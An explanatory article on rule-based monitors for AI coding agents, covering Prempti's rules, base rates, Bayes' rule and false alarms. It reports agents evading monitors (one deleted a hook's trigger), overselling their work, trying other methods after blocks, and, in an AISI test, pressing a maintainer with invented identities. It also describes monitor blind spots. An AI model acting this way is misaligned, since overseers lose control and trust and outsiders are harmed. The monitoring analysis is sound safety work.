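# Base rates and false alarms in rule-based monitoring of AI agents

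## How rule-based monitors watch an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Over many steps, it runs commands, edits files and fetches web pages for a user, often on a real machine and with the user's own credentials. Some developers and companies therefore place a monitor between the agent and the machine, or use one to check the log afterwards. The simplest monitor is a set of rules. A rule, which security engineers also call a signature, is a fixed pattern or condition, such as "a shell command that deletes a whole directory", and it raises an alarm when an action matches it. The main difficulty is that most of a rule's alarms can be false even if it did well in a test, because nearly everything an agent does is harmless and the rule therefore has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a correct one.

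### A coding session and what a monitor can see

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure software, described a typical case in May 2026. A developer asks a coding agent to refactor a module, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. The agent reads the source files and makes its edits. Then, perhaps because of an unexpected instruction in a file it has just read, it tries to open a file in `~/.ssh`, which holds the user's keys for logging in to other computers, or to write to `~/.aws`, which holds credentials for Amazon's cloud. The developer sees the agent's chat messages but may never learn of the attempt unless something monitors the agent's actions.

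Each of those actions is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its input. The transcript, or log of the whole run, contains these calls, their results and what the model wrote. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) represents each step in a coding agent's transcript as a thought, an action and an observation. A monitor that works during the run can read everything up to the current step, plus the action the agent has proposed but not yet carried out.

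In practice, a monitor usually receives less than that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach their own checks, called hooks, to fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and input, and a hook that runs afterwards can also read the result. Neither runs on anything that is not a tool call. For instance, when a user mentions a file in a prompt with the @ sign, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents directly, and no tool hook runs.

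Some models write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a second language model that read this text and caught misbehaviour such as subverting tests. Rules can detect little in this text because flawed or harmful reasoning has no fixed wording to match.

### From event to verdict

Prempti is a convenient example of a rule-based monitor because its rules are public and short. The team behind Falco, an open-source security tool that watches servers and containers, introduced it on May 12, 2026 as an experimental project, at first for Claude Code only. Suppose the agent asks to install a program by running a command that downloads a script and pipes it straight into the shell, so the script runs before anyone has read it. Prempti then checks the command as follows.

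1. Prempti's hook fires before the command runs and passes the tool call to Falco's rule engine. This is the event.
2. The engine reads the event's fields. Here the tool name is `Bash`, the command-line tool, and another field holds the full text of the command. Others give the working directory and, for file operations, the path.
3. The engine tests each rule's condition against those fields. One rule requires that the tool be `Bash` and that the command contain one of several fragments, among them `| bash` and `| sh`.
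4. The condition is true, and the rule carries a tag for "deny". Prempti blocks the call and returns a message with the reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

*AutoSpec* (2026) defines the third step formally. A predicate is a function that takes an event and returns true or false, and a rule fires on an event when its predicate returns true. The result has no degrees of suspicion, and the rule keeps no record of earlier events unless its author builds one in.

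A team chooses a rule's verdict separately from its condition. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which evaluates models as judges of whether a rule applies, gives 28 rules and recommends a default verdict for each. The defaults are to block an agent that discards local changes in the version-control system git, to ask a person when it rewrites git history or deploys to production, and to allow read-only inspection. A team with different habits could change every default verdict and keep all 28 conditions.

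Prempti's rules can lead to three verdicts. Deny blocks the call, and ask holds it until the user approves or rejects it. A rule with neither tag only logs the call and lets it through. According to Falco's guide for rule authors, the strictest verdict applies when several rules match, and a call that matches no deny or ask rule goes ahead. The default ruleset that CNCF described covers six areas.

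| Area | What the rules look for |
|---|---|
| Working-directory boundary | File access outside the project folder; the verdict is monitor or ask |
| Sensitive paths | Reads and writes in places that hold system settings, keys or cloud credentials; the verdict is deny |
| Sandbox disable | Attempts to switch off the agent's own sandbox, the enclosure that limits what it can reach |
| Threats | Credential access, destructive commands, data sent out of the machine, installs from known malicious hosts |
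| MCP and skill content | Tampering with the files that connect an agent to outside tools or give it new commands |
| Persistence vectors | Changes that would take effect later, such as scripts that git runs automatically |

Falco's guide lists a seventh area, self-protection, whose rules stop the agent from turning Prempti off or editing its rules.

All of these rules apply to the tool call as the agent declares it. Grasso acknowledges in *Introducing Prempti* that if the agent starts a program, Prempti observes the command that started it but not what the program does next. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a check on system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. This check can block a single bad operation while the rest of the program continues. However, system calls are lower-level events than tool calls and less directly related to what the user asked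 for.

### Blocking beforehand and reviewing afterwards

A check before execution can prevent harm, such as a deleted database or a leaked key, while a later review cannot. But the check has less information, because the call has no result yet, and its mistakes disrupt the person doing the work. A wrong denial blocks a legitimate step, and an unnecessary request for approval stops the session until somebody answers. A later review interrupts nobody and can take in the whole transcript.

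Teams can move from one arrangement to the other. Prempti has a monitor mode, in which every rule runs but every call proceeds, and a default guardrails mode, in which verdicts take effect. CNCF recommends using monitor mode for a few sessions to see what the agent touches, then adjusting the rules before turning on guardrails mode. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave similar advice for computer networks in its 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. It recommends activating only a few sensors at first, with blocking turned off, because a new installation is likely to produce many false alarms until someone has tuned it.

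### Lists of forbidden actions and lists of allowed ones

Prempti's default rules mostly list what an agent must not do and let everything else through. The opposite design lists what the agent may do and blocks the rest or asks the user about it. Claude Code combines the two. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks a deny list, an ask list and an allow list in that order and applies the first match. A broad deny entry therefore overrides a narrower allow entry, so a user who denies all commands for Amazon's cloud cannot then permit just the harmless ones. In Manual mode, Claude Code generally asks before running a shell command that is on none of the lists, unless it recognises the command as read-only. Even `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, needs approval the first time, and the user can then choose not to be asked again.

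The most important difference between the designs is how they treat actions that nobody anticipated. A list of forbidden actions lets unforeseen harm pass unnoticed, while a list of allowed actions sets off an alarm for unforeseen ordinary work. Almost everything agents do is ordinary work, so the second design will raise many false alarms. *Parallax* (2026) takes a middle course by sending unanticipated actions to a further check. Its policy file has sections for actions to deny, check further or allow, and any action that matches none of them is also checked further.

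### Why teams use rules

Rule-based monitors are fast. Parallax, whose policy files typically hold 50 to 200 rules, checks most actions in under a millisecond. Wang and Poskitt (2025) report that *AgentSpec*, a small language for writing such rules, adds a delay of milliseconds. These are the designers' own measurements, but they are plausible because the work is mostly comparing strings. Comparing strings also takes little compute, and a rule engine makes no model calls. A model-based monitor, which is a language model instructed to judge the agent's actions, has to process text for every action it checks.

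Rules also treat tool calls with identical fields identically, so an engineer can run a new rule on last month's transcripts and see exactly what it would have flagged. Persuasive text can't change a rule's result either. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules regardless of what the model has read.

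Finally, a person can read why a rule-based monitor flagged an action. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* makes this its main selling point. The policy is a text file that a team can review and share, and each block traces back to a rule in it. This helps most after a false alarm. NIST noted that an analyst who can view a network monitor's detection code can work out why an alert appeared and whether to believe it.

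Even if a rule is fast, consistent, easy to understand and takes little compute to run, nearly all of its alarms can still be false.

### Four outcomes and four measures

For any action, the monitor either raises an alarm or does not, and the action either was harmful or was not.

| | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | True positive | False positive (false alarm) |
| No alarm | False negative (miss) | True negative |

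The rule against piping into a shell can easily produce a false positive. In the version CNCF prints, one of the text fragments that trigger the rule is `| sh`. That fragment also appears in `| sha256sum`, which runs a common program for verifying downloads. The rule would therefore block an agent's command if the agent piped a file into that program to check for tampering.

Other false positives come from rules that match exactly what they were written to match. The `known_hosts` file in CNCF's scenario lists servers a machine has connected to before. An agent following a planted instruction might read it to find more targets. An agent diagnosing a failed connection to the code server might read it too, and the two tool calls would be identical. Whether the alarm is true depends on the task and on what led up to the call, neither of which is in the fields the rule tests.

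Rule-based monitors can also miss ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues ran a coding agent on 300 software-repair tasks alongside a monitor that compared its sequences of actions with predefined rules. The agent failed 152 of the tasks, and in 35 of those the monitor never fired. In these cases the agent had changed the wrong code or written a faulty or incomplete repair, but each step looked normal on its own. A run can therefore fail without matching any predefined rule. The figure is not a miss rate for harmful actions, because these failures came from a lack of competence and were not attacks.

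Four measures summarise the table. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the remainder is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful; intrusion detection researchers call it the Bayesian detection rate. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all monitored actions that are harmful, and it describes the agent's activity, not the monitor.

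People often confuse the false positive rate with precision because both seem to measure how often the monitor is wrong. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, while precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Reviewers have to deal with the alarms, but they never see most of the harmless actions. If a rule flags one in a hundred harmless actions, the share of its alarms that are false can be far higher than one in a hundred.

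A precision figure means little unless the reader knows whether it counts tool calls or sessions. One session may contain hundreds of calls, so the share of harmful calls can be very different from the share of sessions with a harmful call. NIST (2003) warned that a detector may also have a different false positive rate on every network. The same should hold for agents: a rule about file deletion will have a different false positive rate in a team that cleans up temporary folders all day than in one that only edits documents.

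### What intrusion detection is, and why its history matters here

An intrusion detection system is software that watches events in a computer system or network for signs that someone is breaking its security rules. An intrusion prevention system can also try to stop what it finds. The same distinction separates reviewing an agent's actions from blocking them. Many of these systems look for signatures, which are patterns that match known threats. NIST's examples include an attempt to log in remotely as "root", the administrator account with full privileges, and an email whose subject and attachment name match known malware.

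Prempti comes directly from this tradition, since it runs on Falco's existing rule engine. More importantly, it faces the same situation as an intrusion detection system. Such a system reads a very large stream of events, almost none of which are intrusions, and a small number of analysts must look at whatever it flags. According to NIST's guide, no configuration removes all false positives and all misses, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The guide adds that many organisations choose to miss less and accept more false alarms, which take more of their analysts' time.

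Monitoring an agent differs from detecting network intrusions in two ways. A network intruder is often an outsider, whom an unfamiliar address or account can reveal. An agent's harmful call and the thousand harmless ones before it come from the same program under the same user's account, so a rule can distinguish them only by the action itself. Also, an ask verdict often goes to a developer who is busy with other work and wants the task finished, rather than to an analyst whose job is to look for threats. Both differences probably make agent monitoring harder, but the base-rate arithmetic that the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked out for intrusion detection in 1999 still applies.

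## Calculating what share of alarms will be true

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Suppose a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f checks N actions in a day, and the base rate is b. It then raises N × b × r true alarms and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

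This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm. A team can measure r and f by running the monitor on labelled examples. It can't measure b this way, because whoever assembled the examples chose how many would be harmful.

That decision can make a monitor look far better than it will be in use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of monitors that read agents' transcripts. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested detectors of their own, one of which caught 77% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. About half the sessions in the test set were attacks, so its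 precision was about 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

Odds make the calculation easier to do in one's head. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives:

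odds after an alarm = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The first fraction is the odds of harm before the alarm, and r / f is the likelihood ratio. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio, whatever those odds were.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces the problem with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. One person in 10,000 has the disease. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by the likelihood ratio, 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, raising them from 1:9,999 to about 1:101. A patient who tests positive therefore has roughly a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher number because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

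The odds form also separates the likelihood ratio, which depends on the monitor, from the base rate, which depends on the traffic. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of citations in scientific papers, uses this to explain which benchmark results carry over to real use. If one checker has a higher likelihood ratio than another, its alarms will be more precise at every base rate, so the ranking carries over, but the precision itself changes with the base rate. With 2% of citations faulty, GPT-5.1 reached a precision of only 4%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.

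A detector can have high recall and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, includes a set of pattern rules that caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1. In a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue, 8.9% of the rules' alarms were true, so a reviewer would have done almost as well by picking cases at random. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio was 17, and 60% of its alarms were true.

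A monitor's false positive rate depends partly on the traffic, however, because it varies with the kind of harmless work. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, 11.7% of alarms were true if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

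### Axelsson's small network

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He estimated that, with detailed logging, the site would write about a million audit records a day. An audit record is one entry in the log of what users and programs do. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Intrusions would then account for 20 records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

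A detector at this site that never misses and wrongly flags only 1 harmless record in 100,000 would flag all 20 intrusive records and about 10 of the 999,980 harmless ones. Its precision would be 20 out of 30, or about 67%, so a third of its alarms would be false even though it is better than anyone could reasonably hope for. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49,999 by the likelihood ratio of 100,000 gives the same result, odds of about 2 to 1 that an alarm is true.

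Axelsson thought 70% recall more realistic, which lowers precision to 58%. Even with perfect recall, precision is only 17% at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and 2% at 1 in 1,000. He called the false alarm rate the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system because, when harm is this rare, it can change precision by orders of magnitude, while recall can change it only modestly.

He also worked out the probability that a record is harmless given that no alarm sounded. It is always close to 100% because almost all records are harmless. Even if the detector were switched off, it would be 99.998%. So a vendor who advertises that 99.99% of the actions its monitor let through were safe tells buyers nothing about how much harm the monitor misses.

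The number of intrusions is the weakest of Axelsson's assumptions. He had no data on it, called his probabilities subjective, and said future work had to measure them. The table shows how the result changes, assuming perfect recall, if his number was ten times too high or too low.

| Intrusions at the site | Precision at 1 false alarm per 100,000 | Precision at 1 false alarm per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
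| 20 a day | 95% | 17% |
| 2 a day (Axelsson's assumption) | 67% | 2% |
| 1 every five days | 17% | 0.2% |

So the well-known 67% figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The broader conclusion holds up better, because most alarms are false in every row when the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000.

Axelsson expected the share of true alarms to fall, because faster computers would produce more audit data and he doubted that intrusions would increase at the same rate. This argument applies less well to AI agents. Outside intruders don't attack more often because staff do more work, but an agent is itself the possible source of harm, and one that does twice as much has twice as many chances to do something harmful. The base rate may therefore stay about the same as usage grows, although the number of false alarms will still increase.

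Axelsson's choice of unit matters as much as the number of intrusions. His figure of ten records per intrusion came from an earlier study of the traces that attacks left in the logs of SunOS, an operating system of the time. He then treated every ten records as one "event", which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that wrongly flags 1 event in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day and two true ones, so precision is again 67%. If the detector instead judges each of the million daily records separately, with the same rate of 1 in 100,000, and the security officer treats all the alarms from one intrusion as one case, the officer has two real cases and about ten false ones, so only 17% are real.

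Axelsson acknowledged this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer version he published in 2000, where he wrote that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records. He wrote that a more careful study would use different units for different detectors and kinds of intrusion. Someone who logs in with a stolen password, for example, might leave traces in far more than ten records.

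The longer version also compares the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, which would make between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand true. The best signature-based detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson did not take this as proof that signatures had solved the problem, because the evaluation used simulated traffic and he suspected that its organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background. If so, a rule that closely fitted that background would have looked better than it was. He couldn't check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

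### A million tool calls

The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and 20 of them are harmful, so the base rate is again 2 in 100,000. The company's rules catch 90% of the harmful calls and flag 0.5% of the harmless ones, which would look good in most evaluations.

The rules raise 18 true alarms a day and about 5,000 false ones. Precision is 0.36%, so a reviewer would open about 279 alarms for each real one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.005 = 180, so an alarm raises the odds that a call is harmful from 1:49,999 to about 1:278. That makes an alarm strong evidence, but a flagged call is still almost certainly harmless, even though it is far more likely to be harmful than an average one.

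Rearranging the odds form gives the false positive rate that a team needs in order to reach a chosen precision p:

f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

For a precision of 50%, the last fraction is 1 and f is about 1.8 in 100,000. At that rate there would be 18 false alarms a day, the same as the number of true ones, which means cutting false alarms by a factor of nearly 280. A team that needs only one alarm in ten to be true could accept 162 false alarms a day, a rate of about 1.6 in 10,000. A team that wants nine in ten to be true could accept only two false alarms a day.

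Confirming a false alarm rate as low as 1.8 in 100,000 takes a lot of data. A rule with that rate raises one false alarm in about 55,000 harmless calls, so a test with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless examples has far too few examples to confirm it. The number a team needs depends on sampling and confidence intervals, which come up again in the discussion of live traffic.

Catching all 20 harmful calls would raise this company's precision only from 0.36% to 0.40%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it. A narrower set of rules that caught half as many harmful calls but raised a hundredth of the false alarms would reach 15%, with 9 true alarms and 50 false ones. Those rules would also miss 11 harmful calls a day instead of 2. Whether they would be better overall depends on what the missed calls do, which precision doesn't measure.

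The next table gives precision for a monitor with 90% recall.

| Base rate | False positive rate 5% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 27% | 79% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 15% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.36% | 15% | 50% |

For a monitor with a 0.5% false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true ranges in the table from 79% down to 0.36%, depending on the base rate. A team that doesn't know its base rate can't tell whether such a monitor is excellent or unusable.

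### Calls, sessions and incidents

These figures all count tool calls, but reviewers often look at whole sessions. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.5% per call and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless session of 200 calls sets off no alarms is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% of such sessions contain at least one false alarm.

A rule's false alarms are rarely independent. If a project's build script contains a command that matches a rule, the rule fires every time the agent builds that project, and it may never fire anywhere else. This kind of correlation changes how false alarms are spread across sessions but not their average number. With 200 calls per session and a 0.5% false alarm rate, the average is still one per session. But if each affected session has ten false alarms, only a tenth of sessions are affected. In the extreme case, where either every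 call in a session sets off a false alarm or none does, only 0.5% of sessions have false alarms, with 200 in each.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) gives a measured example of how a small error rate per call adds up over an episode. Raghav tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on agents that another agent was pressing to reveal a secret. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls, stopping the agent at any alarm would have halted most benign episodes. False alarms from rules probably cluster more than those from a probe, since rules treat identical calls identically, but a team should measure this on its own transcripts.

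Misses can cluster as well. Suppose a harmful session contains ten harmful calls and the rules catch 90% of harmful calls on average. If the misses were independent, at least one of the ten calls would almost certainly set off an alarm. But if the agent runs the same command ten times and no rule covers it, all ten get through. Evaluators therefore have to measure recall per session by testing on sessions, because they can't calculate it reliably from recall per call.

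The next table divides the company's million calls into 5,000 sessions of 200 calls each. The rules and the number of harmful calls stay the same throughout. Misses are independent in every row, and false alarms are independent in every row except the last.

| What the reviewer counts | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 18 of 20 | about 5,000 | 0.36% |
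| Sessions, if 20 sessions contain one harmful call each | 19 of 20 | about 3,150 | 0.6% |
| Sessions, if 2 sessions contain ten harmful calls each | 2 of 2 | about 3,160 | 0.06% |
| The same 2 sessions, with false alarms in groups of ten | 2 of 2 | about 500 | 0.4% |

The 19 sessions in the second row include about one in which the rules missed the harmful call but raised a false alarm elsewhere in the session. A monitoring team that reports only "sessions flagged" would count that session as a success.

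Mixing per-session and per-call figures causes bigger errors than any of these differences. *SWE-chat*, a dataset of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, contains 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. Suppose 2% of such sessions include one harmful call, and an engineer combines that 2% with the 90% recall and 0.5% false positive rate measured on calls. Bayes' rule then gives a precision of 79%, which is far too high because the 2% is a rate per session and the other two figures are per call. If errors are independent, a harmless session of 59 calls has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Precision is about 7% when every figure is per session. When every figure is per call, the base rate is about 1 in 3,000 and precision is about 6%.

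Incidents are even harder to put into the formula. One incident might be an instruction planted on a web page that hijacks agents in several sessions. A team can count how many incidents it had last month, but there are no harmless incidents to count, so a false positive rate per incident has no meaning. Reporting the number of incidents caught alongside the number of false alarms per day makes more sense. If the company's 20 harmful calls came from two incidents, its reviewers would open about 2,500 alarms for each incident.

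### What is known about real base rates

Researchers who test monitors often borrow a base rate because they have none of their own. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell that another model is about to do something unethical, computes precision at a base rate of 8%, the share of user queries that are malicious. The paper acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave, but uses it as the closest proxy. *StepShield* uses the 8.1% rate in its own test set and calls it realistic. Both figures are thousands of times higher than 2 in 100,000. *StepShield*'s judge has a precision of 60% at the 8.1% rate, but at 2 in 100,000 only about 1 in 3,000 of its alarms would be true.

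Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is the most detailed of the measurements from real use that have appeared in 2026. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, examined 8,600 transcripts, some from SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's use of coding agents. It looked for "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens a review or a check on its work without the user's permission, and "overselling", in which the agent describes its work to the user more favourably than the transcript supports. A case counted as severe if the agent acted flagrantly or if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. In one session a hook blocked the agent from making changes directly, and the agent deleted the hook's trigger.

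Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. Including milder cases, the figures were 14.7% and 34.7%. A language model judged the sessions using a written rubric, and a second model then argued against each severe verdict. Transluce's researchers reviewed disagreements between the two while refining the rubric. These checks should have removed many false positives among the severe cases, but they don't establish how many remain.

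OpenAI's figures come from a model-based monitor, which is a very different kind of monitoring. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that the company ran it for five months over tens of millions of coding trajectories (agent runs) by its own staff's agents. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, or between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 trajectories, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Many of the 1,000 were deliberate tests by employees trying to provoke bad behaviour, so there were fewer spontaneous cases than alerts.

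At the other end is an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or 8.2%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. Nine of these 10 runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44 runs with the other five models included no such action.

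The AISI case also shows how much the choice of unit matters in practice, since the same events can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or a handful of incidents. Investigators catalogued the 19 actions separately, but most belonged to one sustained line of activity. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent either.

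The next table applies a hypothetical monitor to these frequencies. It classifies whole sessions or runs, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5% per session, which is much stricter than 0.5% per call.

| What was counted | Frequency | Precision of the imaginary monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with unsanctioned action | 8.2% | 94% |
| Transluce: SWE-chat sessions with severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 78% |
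| Transluce: own sessions with severe overselling | 0.1% | 15% |
| OpenAI, from IT Brief UK: trajectories with a moderate alert | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% to 0.2% |

### Why the frequencies differ so much

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts as misbehaviour. Transluce's judge found overselling in 34.7% of one set of SWE-chat transcripts when mild cases counted, and in 1.8% when they didn't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, uses a much broader definition of misalignment between developers and agents. Misalignment occurred in 33.6% of sessions that followed a session without it in the same repository, and in 51.9% of those that followed a session with it. Misalignment under that definition is therefore common and clusters by project, so one team's base rate can be well above another's.

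These figures are all too broad for a rule-based monitor. The right base rate for a rule is the frequency of the harm it is meant to catch. A rule on shell commands, for example, can't catch overselling, because overselling is something the agent writes to the user. For most individual rules, the base rate will be far below the frequency of misbehaviour in general.

The setting matters just as much. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and in 0.0% of its own 3,671 sessions. A session can contain evasion only if it has a check to evade, and many coding sessions have none. One SWE-chat user, whose projects had explicit code review rules, accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half the total. Without those cases, the rate would be a little over 1%.

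AISI's conditions were further still from ordinary use. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately left internet access open. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, so the 8.2% is a poor base rate for a company's coding assistants. One model produced nine of the ten cases, so the figure is better evidence that the rate, and with it the precision of an unchanged rule, can jump when a team changes the model or the task.

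The figures also differ in whether anyone confirmed the cases. AISI's staff examined its 122 runs using automated scanning and expert review. OpenAI's 1,000 are alerts, some of which may be false. Flags can far outnumber real cases. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, and a closer review found only the four incidents already known.

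Bayes' rule applies to these estimates too. The share of sessions that a judge flags is b × r + (1 − b) × f, so an estimate of the true base rate is:

b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a judge flags 1.9% of sessions, catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. The true rate of misbehaviour is then about 1.1%. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless sessions, the same result would be consistent with no misbehaviour. A small false positive rate inflates the estimate more when the behaviour is rarer.

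Misses, unlike false alarms, make the alert rate understate how often misbehaviour occurs. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported on their own, but employees are more likely to notice the obvious cases. The true frequency of moderate misbehaviour at OpenAI could therefore be lower or higher than its alert rate.

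Given this evidence, it makes sense to ask how common harm would have to be for a monitor to be worth using. In odds form, the minimum odds of harm before an alarm are the odds that match the desired precision, divided by the likelihood ratio. A reviewer who wants at least one true alarm in ten needs odds of 1 to 9 after an alarm. With a likelihood ratio of 180, the odds before it must be at least 1 to 1,620. The imaginary session monitor would easily meet this requirement at Transluce's rate for severe evasion in SWE-chat, but at OpenAI's alert rate the odds would be too low by a factor of 6 to 60.

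## Writing rules and testing whether they tell harm from ordinary work

A team can't do much about how rare harm is. If too few of its alarms are true, it has to raise the likelihood ratio by writing conditions that match harmful actions at a much higher rate than harmless ones. This is hard because the same command can be harmful or harmless. On Linux and macOS, for example, `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights. An agent might use it to install a database the user asked for, or to install a program that lets an outsider into the machine. Often the main difference is whether somebody authorised the change, which the text of the command doesn't show, so a rule that matches `sudo` may detect administrative work rather than harm.

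### What coding agents set off on Windows computers

Coding agents already trigger rules that security companies wrote for human intruders. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, analyses seven days of data from its Windows software in June 2026. The software watches how programs behave and either blocks or silently records what looks like an attack. Among the blocking rules that agents triggered, those on access to credentials accounted for 56.2% of hits and those on running suspicious code for 28.8%, counted by the number of machines affected. Among the silent rules, 38.5% of hits were for evading defences and 34.0% were for network traffic of the kind that intruders use to control a machine.

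The credential rule that fired most often looks for a process that decrypts the login data stored in a browser. In one case, Claude Code was automating a browser with GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, and GStack ran a command that decrypted the browser's data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless. Another rule blocked OpenAI's Codex when it tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using a Windows certificate tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a file-transfer tool, which a different rule blocked. Switching methods like this used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, so a rule that looked for the whole sequence would also have raised a false alarm.

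More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch malicious commands disguised with a particular kind of text formatting. Agents now produce similar formatting in ordinary commands, so Sophos has had to tighten the rule.

The percentages are shares of the hits, so they don't give a false positive rate. Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran agents without a hit or how many actions those agents took. Credential rules could fire in one agent session in ten or one in ten thousand and still account for 56.2% of the hits.

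Sophos also argues that some of these alarms are correct no matter who triggers them, because decrypting browser logins or writing to the Windows startup folder is risky in itself. The company has an interest in saying its product works, but the argument has some merit. In one session, Claude Code ran with its permission prompts switched off while a script it had started read the browser's stored credentials, which exposes passwords even if no one intends harm.

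Whether such an alarm is true depends on what the rule is for. The GStack alarm is true if the rule enforces a ban on agents decrypting browser logins, but false if the rule is meant to find agents that steal passwords. The same rule's precision could be close to 100% by one standard and close to zero by the other, so a team has to choose the standard before it labels any test data.

### Testing a rule on matched pairs

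A matched-pair test shows whether a rule responds to harm or only to the kind of work where harm occurs. The team collects harmful sessions, finds or creates a harmless session with a similar task for each, and runs every rule on both sets.

Suppose a rule fires on both sessions in 30 of 100 pairs, on neither in 55, on only the harmful session in 12 and on only the harmless one in 3. Its recall is 42%, its false positive rate on these sessions is 33%, and its likelihood ratio is about 1.3. The 30 pairs in which it fires on both sessions are evidence only that its condition matches the task. All the evidence that it detects harm comes from the 15 pairs in which it fires on one session, which split 12 to 3. If harm made no difference to whether the rule fired, a split of 12 to 3 or better would occur by chance slightly less than 2% of the time, so the rule probably responds to harm, but only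 weakly.

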